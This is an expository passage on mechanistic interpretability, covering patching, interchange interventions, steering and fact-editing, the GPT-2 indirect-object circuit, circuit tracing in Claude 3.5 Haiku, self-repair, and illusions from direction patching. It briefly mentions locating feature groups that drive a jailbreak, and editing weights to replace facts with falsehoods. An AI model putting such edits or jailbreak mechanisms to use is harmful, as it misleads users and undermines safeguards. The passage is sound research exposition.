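Restoring P when everything else is corrupted tests whether P is enough, while corrupting P when everything else is intact tests whether the model needs it. In the first row, P is like one of the burglar alarm's two sensors, which seemed to carry all of the effect or none of it. In the second row, the tests disagree in the opposite direction. Someone who doesn't yet know how the parts combine should therefore patch in both directions, and also patch some components at the same time.

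### Interchange interventions

Patching can locate the components that matter without explaining what they compute. In 2021 Atticus Geiger and colleagues proposed using patching to test hypotheses about the algorithm a network follows. They call such a test an interchange intervention.

Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. It might first compute *s* = *a* + *b* and then add *c*, or first compute *t* = *b* + *c* and then add *a*. Both algorithms give the right answer to every sum, so no experiment on inputs and outputs could distinguish them.

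Suppose a researcher thinks a certain group of neurons stores *s*. She runs the network on 1 + 2 + 3 and replaces the activations of those neurons with the ones they had on 5 + 3 + 4. If the neurons store *s*, the network should add 5 + 3 = 8 to the original 3 and answer 11. If they store *t* instead, it should add the original 1 to 3 + 4 = 7 and answer 8. If they play no part, it should still answer 6.

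She repeats this with many pairs of sums. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. At 100%, the algorithm exactly summarizes the network's causal structure at the hypothesis's level of detail, and below that it is an approximation. A failed prediction can also mean that she has the right algorithm but looked for *s* in the wrong neurons.

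Millière and Buckner use this framework, which Geiger's group calls causal abstraction, to unify the other methods, including ordinary patching and removing information with a series of probes.

### Steering and edits to weights

In steering, the researcher adds a chosen direction **v** to the activations while the model runs:

**h**′ = **h** + α**v**

The number α sets the strength of the steering. The direction might come from a probe, as in Othello-GPT, or from the average difference between the activations for two kinds of text, such as polite and rude replies. Steering resembles stimulating a brain region and has the same weakness, since the added activation may be unlike any that the model computes on its own.

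Some directions have little effect on behaviour even when they seem to represent a relevant concept. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) include a preliminary finding that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether steering with it will work. This makes sense, since a direction can only influence the output if later parts of the network respond to it.

All the edits described so far last for a single run. A change to the weights stays in place for every later input. Fine-tuning is one way to make such a change, but researchers can also calculate one directly. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a table of weights *W*, and that for a certain input **k**, standing for France, it produces an output that leads the model to say "Paris". To make the layer produce a different output **v**′ for the same input, the researcher can use

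*W*′ = *W* + (**v**′ − *W***k**)**k**ᵀ / (**k**ᵀ**k**)

The new weights give *W*′**k** = **v**′, as intended. The output stays the same for inputs at right angles to **k** but partly changes for inputs that partly overlap with it, so related facts may change as well. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues altered individual facts in GPT models using a version of this method that limits how much the outputs for other inputs change.

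### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known study to combine several of these methods. The researchers examined GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They used 15 templates, filled with random names, places and objects, to generate test sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which should continue with "Mary", the indirect object.

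They measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which corresponds to making "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. These figures compare only the two names, and the model sometimes prefers a third word to either, which is probably why *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports only 79.7% accuracy for the same model on the same kind of sentence.

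A simple algorithm would solve the task by finding all the names so far, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards to look for the heads that do this. They used path patching, a variant of patching that replaces a head's activation only along chosen routes, to separate the head's direct influence on the output from its influence through other heads. The replacement activations came from sentences with the same grammar but three different names, so no name was repeated. Because these replacements corrupted a clean run, a large drop in the logit difference meant that a head mattered.

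Corrupting any of three heads in the later layers caused a large drop. At the end of the sentence, these heads gave "Mary" 59% of their attention on average. The researchers suspected that the heads copy whatever name they attend to, so they calculated what each head would write if it attended entirely to a single name. In over 95% of cases, that name was among the five words the head promoted most, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called the three heads name movers.

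The researchers then investigated why the name movers attend to Mary and not to John. Using path patching, they identified four earlier heads that affect where the name movers attend. Corrupting all four at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John". These four heads mostly attend to the second "John", and they pass on both the name to avoid and the position where it first occurred. The position has the greater effect. The researchers traced the position information to still earlier heads that detect the repetition. Corrupting the position that those heads indicated lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as corrupting the four later heads did. Changing the repeated name while keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect.

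In total they found 26 heads, which they sorted into seven classes:

| Class | What its heads do |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word |
| Induction heads | Use that information at the second "John" to locate the first |
| Duplicate token heads | Attend from the second "John" directly to the first |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry this to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
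| Name mover heads | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy the name if the ordinary name movers are missing |

Earlier work had shown that induction heads continue repeated patterns. After "the cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head uses the earlier "cat sat" to make "sat" more likely. In this circuit, the model instead uses these heads' output to mark a position. The researchers would have misunderstood this role if they had relied on what the heads usually do.

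### Testing the circuit

To test whether these heads really account for the behaviour, Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit, apart from the MLPs and a few other components that they left alone throughout, with its average value. They had found that setting activations to zero gave noisy results. Let *F*(*M*) be the average logit difference for the whole model *M*, and *F*(*C*) the difference when only the circuit *C* is working normally. They called the circuit faithful if the two are close. The gap was

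|*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| = 0.46

or 13% of 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

Faithfulness is a weak test by itself. If a model contained two identical circuits and either was enough, a researcher who had found only one of them would get a perfect result. Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads, and its gap was only 0.1, even smaller than that of the fuller circuit. They therefore added a test of completeness, which asks whether the circuit and the model still match after the same damage. For any set of heads *K* within the circuit,

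|*F*(*M* without *K*) − *F*(*C* without *K*)|

should be small. The full circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or a whole class at once, while the simpler circuit failed. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some for which the gap was as high as 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. So the circuit is a good description of how these heads work together in the intact model, but something in the model that the researchers hadn't identified can keep the behaviour going after certain kinds of damage.

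A third test, minimality, checked whether every head was worth including. Each head changed the result by at least 1% of the original difference in at least one combination. This rules out irrelevant heads, but 1% is a low threshold.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to find a way to make the model fail. If the model avoids whichever name is repeated, repeating both names should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, and the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Repeating John instead gave an error rate of 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

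Even this detailed account doesn't explain what the MLPs contribute, although the model can't do the task if all the MLPs after the first layer are knocked out together. It also covers only one kind of sentence in one small model. In GPT-2 medium, a larger version, the researchers again found a few heads that directly affect the output, but not all of them attend to the two names.

The circuit has since become a standard example, so when researchers use an AI system to analyse it, the system may recall the published account rather than discover the circuit from its analysis. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 recites much of that account, while wrongly crediting the work to Anthropic.

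### Tracing circuits in a production model

In March 2025 Anthropic published a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model it had released the previous October. A single neuron or attention head may take part in many unrelated tasks, so the researchers worked with features, which are the units of a second network trained to imitate the model's MLPs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Only a small number of features are active at a time, and many respond to something recognizable, such as mentions of Texas. The second network for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

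The researchers replace the MLPs with these features to get a "replacement model". For each prompt, they draw a graph of how the active features influence each other and the output. They discard the weaker connections and group related features by hand. The graph describes the replacement model, which is an imperfect copy. In tests on a smaller 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of a set of prompts that excluded the easiest ones. The researchers correct the remaining errors for each graph so that the outputs match, but the mechanisms may still differ. They treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing the features in the original model.

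One prompt studied in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have memorized the answer, or it could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital. The attribution graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin", alongside a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on those for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California taken from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is essentially an interchange intervention, with the state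 as the intermediate value.

The study also found evidence that the model plans rhymes ahead. The researchers asked for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model ended the second line with "habit" instead. The same kind of edit at other positions had no effect. The researchers also inserted features for a chosen word in 25 random poems, and the model ended the line with that word in 70% of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their features didn't capture the plan.

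Some of the findings would have been hard to get by asking the model. To add 36 and 59, the model estimates the size of the answer along one route, works out the last digit along another, and combines the two results. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, its answer described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

By their own rough estimate, Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Even in those cases, they say they captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. One reason is that the graphs take the model's attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved between positions but not why it moved.

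Newer results are narrower. Grouping the features by hand is slow, so Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave the task to a language model. On 100 prompts like the one about Dallas, its groupings included the intermediate step in 97. That is much higher than a quarter, but it applies to a single type of question, and researchers already knew what to look for. Patel and colleagues also automatically annotated 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia text and had a language model pick out those a person should examine. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated the description of the features as well as their grouping. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, they found groups of features responsible for a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to give harmful advice it would normally refuse) and could use those groups to steer the model.

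Automation saves labour, but it doesn't recover what the graphs leave out. Two leading teams have meanwhile lowered their ambitions. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability group said it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards solving specific safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, which now prioritises work that could help with safety within about 18 months.

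### Whether interventions improve on benchmarks and probes

Most people judge language models by benchmarks, standard sets of test questions. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) argue that these are poor evidence of what a model can do. Models soon match the human score on a new benchmark, partly because developers optimize for it. The questions also leak into the training data. GPT-4, for example, did much worse on programming problems from the competition site Codeforces when they were too old or too recent to be in its training data.

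Millière and Buckner also question whether a test designed for people measures the same thing in a model. Psychologists test whether children understand that someone else can hold a false belief. In 2023 Michal Kosinski found that GPT-3 did about as well on such tests as nine-year-olds, but Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to the stories made the model's performance much worse. A score doesn't show how a model arrived at its answers, so even a model that passed every variation might, Millière and Buckner say, be doing something quite different from a child.

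They think interventions can fill this gap, and one of their examples supports this well. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained small transformers to do addition in which the numbers wrap around, as on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. The networks soon memorized every training example but did badly on new ones. Much later in training, they suddenly began to get the new ones right. The researchers analysed the internals and found that the networks had learned to turn each number into a rotation and combine the rotations, like turning a clock hand twice. This mechanism had been growing steadily while the score on new examples was still low, so someone watching only the score would have thought the networks were still just memorizing.

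Belinda Li and colleagues also created an internal state that matched no text the model had read. They took two passages, each describing someone emptying a different beaker, and combined parts of the model's activations for both. After this edit, the model's continuations were more often consistent with both beakers being empty than they were after either passage alone, though not always. The same edit failed in a network with random weights, so the effect depended on what the model had learned.

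The argument for intervening is strongest against probes, because an intervention directly tests whether the model uses the information a probe finds. It is weaker against benchmarks. An intervention can distinguish memorizing from calculating in a small network, but it can't show whether a mechanism amounts to understanding false beliefs unless someone first says what kind of mechanism would count. Interventions also cover far fewer behaviors, since a benchmark can test a model on thousands of questions in an afternoon, whereas Wang and colleagues needed a whole study to explain how a model handles one kind of sentence.

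The methods are also hard to apply in practice because they require access to a model's internals, and many need a great deal of computing. Millière and Buckner add that the methods will probably produce illusions of their own, in which an edit has the predicted effect for the wrong reason.

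## Why an internal edit can mislead about how a network works

An edit shows how a network behaves after someone has altered it, but researchers usually want to know how it worked before. The difference matters most when the rest of the network responds to the edit. Brains compensate for damage partly by reorganizing over weeks or months. Language models also compensate, within a single run, even though their weights stay fixed during the experiment.

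### Later layers compensate for a missing one

Wang and colleagues had found backup heads in GPT-2, which copy the right name when the usual heads are missing. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for similar behaviour in a 7-billion-weight language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that each ask for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played.

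Researchers measured each layer's importance in two ways. The first was its direct effect, which is how much the layer's own output raises the score of the model's preferred answer. The second was how far that score fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts. Later layers also use the layer's output, so the fall should usually be at least as large as the direct effect, but for most prompts and layers it was smaller.

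The later layers had changed what they did. When the researchers ablated the attention heads in layer 18, for example, those in layer 20 raised the answer's score much more than before. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the model's top-scoring answer, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads come from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it doesn't rely too much on any of them. But DeepMind had trained this model without dropout.

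In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models, but the amount varied greatly between tokens, and ablating a head sometimes raised the score. They doubted that a single mechanism could explain self-repair.

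Possibly 30% of the self-repair came from a step that researchers often ignore. Before a model turns its final running total into scores, it divides the total by a number *S* that is proportional to the total's size. Removing a head usually shrinks the total, so the model divides by a smaller number *S*′ and everything that remains counts for more. If the token's score was *L* and the head's direct effect changes by Δ*D*, then, with no other response,

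change in score = (*S*/*S*′ − 1)*L* + (*S*/*S*′)Δ*D*

Suppose *S*/*S*′ is 1.02, *L* is 15 and Δ*D* is −0.5. The score changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. More than half of the head's contribution seems to have been restored, although no other component behaves differently.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) suggests that much of the remaining self-repair isn't repair either, because the components that seem to compensate were already opposing the ablated one. Suppose one neuron adds 4 to the right answer's score and a later neuron subtracts a quarter of whatever the first one adds. Together they contribute 3. Ablating the first neuron therefore lowers the score by 3 instead of 4. This looks like a repair of 1, but the later neuron is still following the same rule and now has nothing to subtract.

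A single ablation can't distinguish such a counterweight from a backup that switches on, so Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the edit. They had four models judge whether statements were true, and paired each statement with a near-identical one that had the opposite answer. In each model they found one or two neurons that accounted for just over half of the preference for the right verdict. They then set these neurons to values between the normal one (λ = 1) and the one for the paired statement (λ = −1). The contribution *E* of a counterweight should follow a straight line,

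*E*(λ) = *c* + γλ

with a negative slope γ. A backup that switches on would stay level at first and then rise.

Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of those, 52 were counterweights and the other 16 reinforced the signal. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two more, with a typical error of 9% of each unit's range. In GPT-2's name circuit, seven of the ten heads that the edit could affect followed the rule, all as counterweights. These proportions may not hold for whole models, because the researchers chose units from the four models whose own output promotes or suppresses words for truth and falsity.

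Counterweights also may not explain everything. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads, one at a time, from Pythia-410M, a small open model. Suppression from other heads fell almost to zero, as the counterweight account predicts, but backup heads also contributed more.

A small effect from an ablation doesn't show that a component was unimportant in the intact network. It helps to vary the strength of the edit and to compare it with a meaningless disturbance of the same size. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports such a comparison in a vision model. The network's compensation for a missing block depended on what the block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

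### Directions that do more than the whole

When researchers patch a whole component, they give it values that it computes for some input. But they often patch only one direction in its activations, to try to isolate one piece of information. This can create a mixture of values that the component never produces by itself.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed the danger with a tiny network that copies its input. It turns the input *x* into three hidden values and then computes the output *y*:

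**h** = (*x*, 0, *x*),  *y* = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃

The first value varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output, but it is always 0. The input therefore affects the output only through the third.

Now suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in information from a run on 5, using only the direction midway between the first two hidden values. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch has used the difference in the first value between the two runs to activate the second value. The direction therefore seems to carry the input, even though the third value, which actually carries it, hasn't changed.

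Makelov and colleagues found what looked like the same effect in GPT-2's name task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching it changes the model's answer as intended, to look in one MLP for a direction that records whether the repeated name came first or second. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for that MLP. Patching the learned direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, while patching the whole MLP increased the preference by 8%. When Makelov and colleagues took out the part of the direction that the next weights map to zero, the effect fell to 13.5%. They concluded that the patch had activated a dormant pathway.

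Some of the researchers who had developed DAS disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They applied the same test to the third value in the tiny network. Removing the ignored part of that direction leaves only a fifth of its effect, so the output becomes 1.8 instead of 5. The test therefore rejects even the direction that carries the input. They also pointed out that patching the MLP direction changed which name GPT-2 preferred in only about 4% of cases, which they would count as a failure to find anything. Patching a direction in the residual stream changed the preferred name in about 70% of cases.

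The reply is right about the test. Makelov and colleagues themselves noted that the distinction between real and illusory directions is artificial in the tiny network, because it depends on the axes used to describe the hidden values. But the reply does not make clear why one direction in an MLP should have a larger effect than the whole MLP.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain in *Whose Effect Is It?* that when an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. So if one part has an effect of 3 and the whole has an effect of 1, the rest must have an effect of about −2. DAS is usually trained to find a direction that makes the new answer as probable as possible, so it favours directions whose effects the rest of the activation normally cancels.

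One of the tests used film reviews read by Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model. Just before the output, patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the input, but the learned direction moved the answer three times as far. Training directions to match the effect of changing the input removed most of the excess, and this held across fourteen models.

Their remedy takes little extra work. Researchers should also patch the whole state at the same place, and if a learned direction has a larger effect than the whole state, they should not count that as stronger evidence. By this standard, even the example that Makelov and colleagues offered as a success is somewhat inflated, because their direction in the residual stream changed the preference by 140.7%, while patching the whole residual stream changed it by 123.6%.

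### Where a fact is stored and where to change it

Before editing facts in GPT models, Kevin Meng and colleagues tried to locate those facts with a method called causal tracing. They added random noise to the numbers representing the subject of a sentence, such as "Paris", so that the model could no longer complete the sentence correctly. Then they restored the original activations in one place and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. On average, early and middle MLP layers had the largest effects, and editing those layers worked well.

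In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether this held for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in the 28-layer model GPT-J and used Meng's method at several layers to replace each fact with a falsehood. If the edits work by overwriting the stored fact, they should work best in the layers where tracing finds it.

Edits were not more successful where the tracing results were stronger. At layer 6, the editing method's usual choice, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was −0.13, and it was close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. One reason may be that the edits rarely failed. Average success was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation to predict. Results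 were similar with other editing methods, models and measures of success.

Hase and colleagues then made the editing task more like tracing by adding noise to the subject and editing the model to give the true answer anyway. Tracing results now predicted editing success to some extent, but the choice of layer still predicted it much better.

The results make sense if storing a fact is different from controlling the answer. Tracing measures where information about the fact passes through the model in an ordinary run, while editing measures where a change can determine the output. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching a single direction is roughly equivalent to the kind of weight edit Meng used. An edit could therefore work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact.

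A successful edit is weak evidence about where a fact was stored. The evidence would be stronger if the same edit failed at other layers, or if editing a layer worked better for facts that tracing linked more strongly to it. Hase and colleagues point out that researchers who validate a location by editing it usually don't check for either result.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

Edward Moore showed that an experimenter who sees only inputs and outputs may be unable to tell two machines apart. Looking inside should help, but many explanations of how the machine works may remain. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute XOR by checking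 for "at least one, but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

Researchers tried every subset of a network's neurons and connections and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates that fitted their activations. They also started with two candidate algorithms and used interchange interventions to find where the network might carry them out. They found 159 places with a perfect score, including at least one for each algorithm.

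The number of circuit interpretations grew with the size of the network. The median rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number. In a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

Some of these conflicts are mild, since Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as rivals if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. XOR has only four possible inputs, so it offers few chances to tell algorithms apart. A language model offers far more chances, but it also has far more possible circuits, and nobody can list them all.

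Stricter tests would eliminate some candidate explanations. For example, Wang and colleagues' completeness test can detect when a circuit omits a duplicate. Preferring the smallest circuit is less helpful, because it didn't single out one explanation in these experiments and one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an explanation.

Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic reply that any explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. That is reasonable for someone who will use the network only in conditions like those already tested. In other conditions, two circuits that have given the same predictions so far may give different ones, so it matters which one the network uses.

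### Parts that matter only in combination

The two directions of patching can disagree about how much a component matters. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call the difference an interaction effect. In the notation of mediation analysis, with 1 for the clean input and 0 for the corrupted one,

interaction = [*Y*(1, *M*(1)) − *Y*(1, *M*(0))] − [*Y*(0, *M*(1)) − *Y*(0, *M*(0))]

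The first bracket is how much the output drops when a researcher corrupts the component in a clean run, and the second is how much it rises when she restores the component in a corrupted run. With the switch off, the difference for either motion sensor in the burglar alarm is 0 − 1 = −1, because each sensor can replace the other. For a component that works only together with another, the difference is 1 − 0 = 1.

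Ranking heads in GPT-2's name circuit by their individual effects misses part of the circuit, whether the edit corrupts a head in a clean run or restores one in a corrupted run. Corrupting a backup head has little effect because the ordinary name movers are still working. Restoring heads avoids this problem but misses the heads that detect the repeated name, because their work matters only if other heads are also active.

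Scores for single heads also fail to predict the effect of ablating a group. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 heads of the circuit, the model's preference for the right name fell by about 4.7, but it fell by only 3.68 when they ablated all 144 heads in the model.

Researchers might not notice the problem if they test their methods on artificial networks with known circuits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 networks that a program called Tracr had built directly from written algorithms, and 99 had no interaction effects. A method could do well on these networks and still miss components in a trained model.

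One remedy is to score sets of components together. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does this for attention heads, testing removal and recovery on the same set. The paper cautions that its method differs from single-head ranking in both what it scores and how it searches, so comparing the two can't show that the search itself is better.

Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, removed units singly and in pairs from a network whose structure he had designed. Removing single units was enough to find the critical ones, and removing pairs revealed which units could replace each other. Even pairs did not reliably reveal units that work only in combination. Increasing the number of tested pairs from 4 to 56 raised the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of untested edits from 0.63 to 0.88.

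A large model has too many combinations of components to test them all, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest using interaction effects as a warning. If a component's interaction effect is close to zero, its individual score is probably a fair guide. If the effect is large, the researcher needs to test the component together with others.

### Choosing the parts

All of these experiments depend on how researchers divide the network. Many look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of features. The researcher chooses the length of the list, which affects what she finds. A short list might contain one feature for dogs, while a longer one might have separate features for terriers, sheepdogs and so on. Researchers call this feature splitting.

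Splitting can change the result of an edit. Suppose someone ablates a feature to find out whether a model uses the idea of a dog to answer a question about terriers. With the short list, she removes everything the model represents about dogs. With the long list, she might remove the sheepdog feature, see no effect, and conclude that the model doesn't use the idea.

Many researchers treat splitting as a sign that they haven't yet found the network's true features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) questions whether there is one true decomposition. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is real. A simple operation at one level is often a whole mechanism at the level below. Williams and colleagues defend explanatory pluralism, the view that different purposes can require different models of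 the same system. A researcher who wants to detect deception may need to divide a network differently from one who wants to know how it generalizes.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) take the opposite view. They argue that a network's internal computation is itself an explanation of its behaviour, the "ur-explanation", and that there is only one. On this view, a human explanation that gives the same outputs as the network is faithful only to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer.

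The two positions are more compatible than they seem. Pluralists can agree that the network performs one definite series of calculations, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi can agree that people may summarize it in more or less detail. Feature splitting is harmless if the finer features divide up the coarser one, since a model can represent both dogs and terriers. Two lists whose features partly overlap, with neither list subdividing the other, are more troubling because an edit defined by one list may have no counterpart in the other.

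Pluralism also doesn't solve the problem Méloux and colleagues raised, because they held the purpose and the level of detail fixed and still found explanations that contradict each other. A network can be described correctly at more than one level, as a body can be described by its organs or its cells. But if two explanations each name a different algorithm as the only one the network uses to compute XOR, they can't both be right. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports prediction and intervention, and researchers would still need new experiments to choose between such explanations by that standard.

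### Results that hold for one set of prompts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define faithfulness relative to a particular set of inputs. The evidence from any edit is also limited to the inputs tested, because a researcher makes the edit while the model processes a particular prompt. If she edits attention heads only on sentences about two people and a gift, she has no evidence about what those heads do when the model processes a legal contract.

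A small change to the prompts can alter which parts seem important. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the heads in GPT-2 small on the name task by patching in each direction, then compared the two rankings. The correlation between them was 0.919 when the corrupted prompts swapped the two names, but fell to 0.509 when they used three different names. In GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. The task was the same each time, so a researcher who used only swapped names could easily think that the direction of patching hardly matters.

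A learned direction can also overfit the prompts it was trained on. In one experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, such as the cities of two landmarks. Wu and colleagues objected that such a direction would probably not work for any other fact and might only force one particular answer. They recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

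The GPT-2 name circuit shows how an explanation can fall short outside its original prompts. When Wang and colleagues repeated both names, the model made more errors, as they had predicted, but it still preferred the right name about three times out of four. The proposed algorithm discards every repeated name, so it would have had none left to output. It therefore leaves out something that helps the model on these prompts. The original sentences didn't reveal this gap because they never repeated both names.

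## Testing a neural network's behaviour across contexts

Wang and colleagues exposed the gap in their account of GPT-2 by writing prompts that repeated both names. Such a test needs no access to the model's internals. How much it shows depends on its design, especially on whether the prompts differ in ways that distinguish rival accounts of how the model works.

### Benchmark scores and behavioural experiments

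A benchmark score is an average, so very different patterns of errors can produce the same score. A model that scores 60% might get 60% of every kind of question right, or it might get all of one half right and 20% of the other half. Someone choosing between two models may not care which, but someone studying how a model works needs to know which kinds of question it gets wrong.

Psychologists who study animals have the same problem. Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022), in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, point out that many different cognitive processes can produce any one behaviour. They contrast "success-testing", which asks whether an animal or machine can solve a problem, with "signature-testing", which looks for errors, biases and other patterns that a particular process would leave. Taylor (2015), in *The signature testing approach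 to the evolution of intelligence*, had already complained that a century of success-testing in humans and animals had led to much debate and little progress.

In a behavioural experiment, the researcher changes one thing about the input, keeps everything else the same, and compares the network's behaviour between conditions. The researcher chooses a change for which rival hypotheses predict different results. Researchers can also build benchmarks from such comparisons. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* recommends that designers first define the ability they want to measure, divide it into components, and state how behaviour should change when they make the task harder or limit the resources available.

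### Designs that separate hypotheses

The simplest design is the minimal pair, two inputs that differ in one respect. Suppose a language model continues "The key to the cabinet" with "is" rather than "are". It may have matched the verb to the subject, "key", or to the nearest noun, "cabinet". Changing "cabinet" to "cabinets" separates the two hypotheses, because a model that uses the nearest noun should now prefer "are". Researchers tested language models' grammar this way well before ChatGPT.

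Another design changes the wording of a problem but not its solution. A model that can work out how many apples Anna has left should do equally well when asked how many stamps Omar has left. If its accuracy falls, its method depended on something in the original wording.

A researcher can also give a model an unfamiliar version of a familiar task. Python numbers the items in a list from 0, but Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues asked models to work out what Python programs would do if the numbering started from 1. The models did worse on this and other altered tasks than on the usual versions. Such a comparison is fair only if the unfamiliar version is no harder in itself, which the researcher has to check.

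The remaining design involves looking for the errors that a particular algorithm would produce. Someone who adds 47 and 38 in columns but forgets to carry the 1 will answer 75, while someone who estimates is more likely to say 84 or 86. A wrong answer can therefore reveal more about the method than the right one, which both people would sometimes reach.

### Embers of Autoregression

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) combined several of these designs. They began by asking what a language model's training prepares it to do, much as a biologist might ask about an animal's habitat. Clark's nutcrackers, for example, store thousands of seeds a year and must find them months later. They do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, a related species that relies much less on stored seeds.

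Developers train language models mainly to predict the next word of text from the internet. McCoy and colleagues predicted that this would affect performance even on tasks with a single correct answer, where the likelihood of the text should not matter. They expected models to do better when the task is common on the internet, when the correct answer is likely text and, to a lesser extent, when the input is likely text.

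One of their tasks was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". People often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers in online forums, and a shift of 3 is well known because Julius Caesar used it. Different methods of decoding should leave different patterns:

| How a model might decode the message | Expected accuracy |
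|---|---|
| Apply the same rule to every letter, whatever the shift | The same for every shift |
| Count back through the alphabet, with occasional slips | Lower for larger shifts |
| Rely on practice with particular shifts | High only for shifts that are common online |

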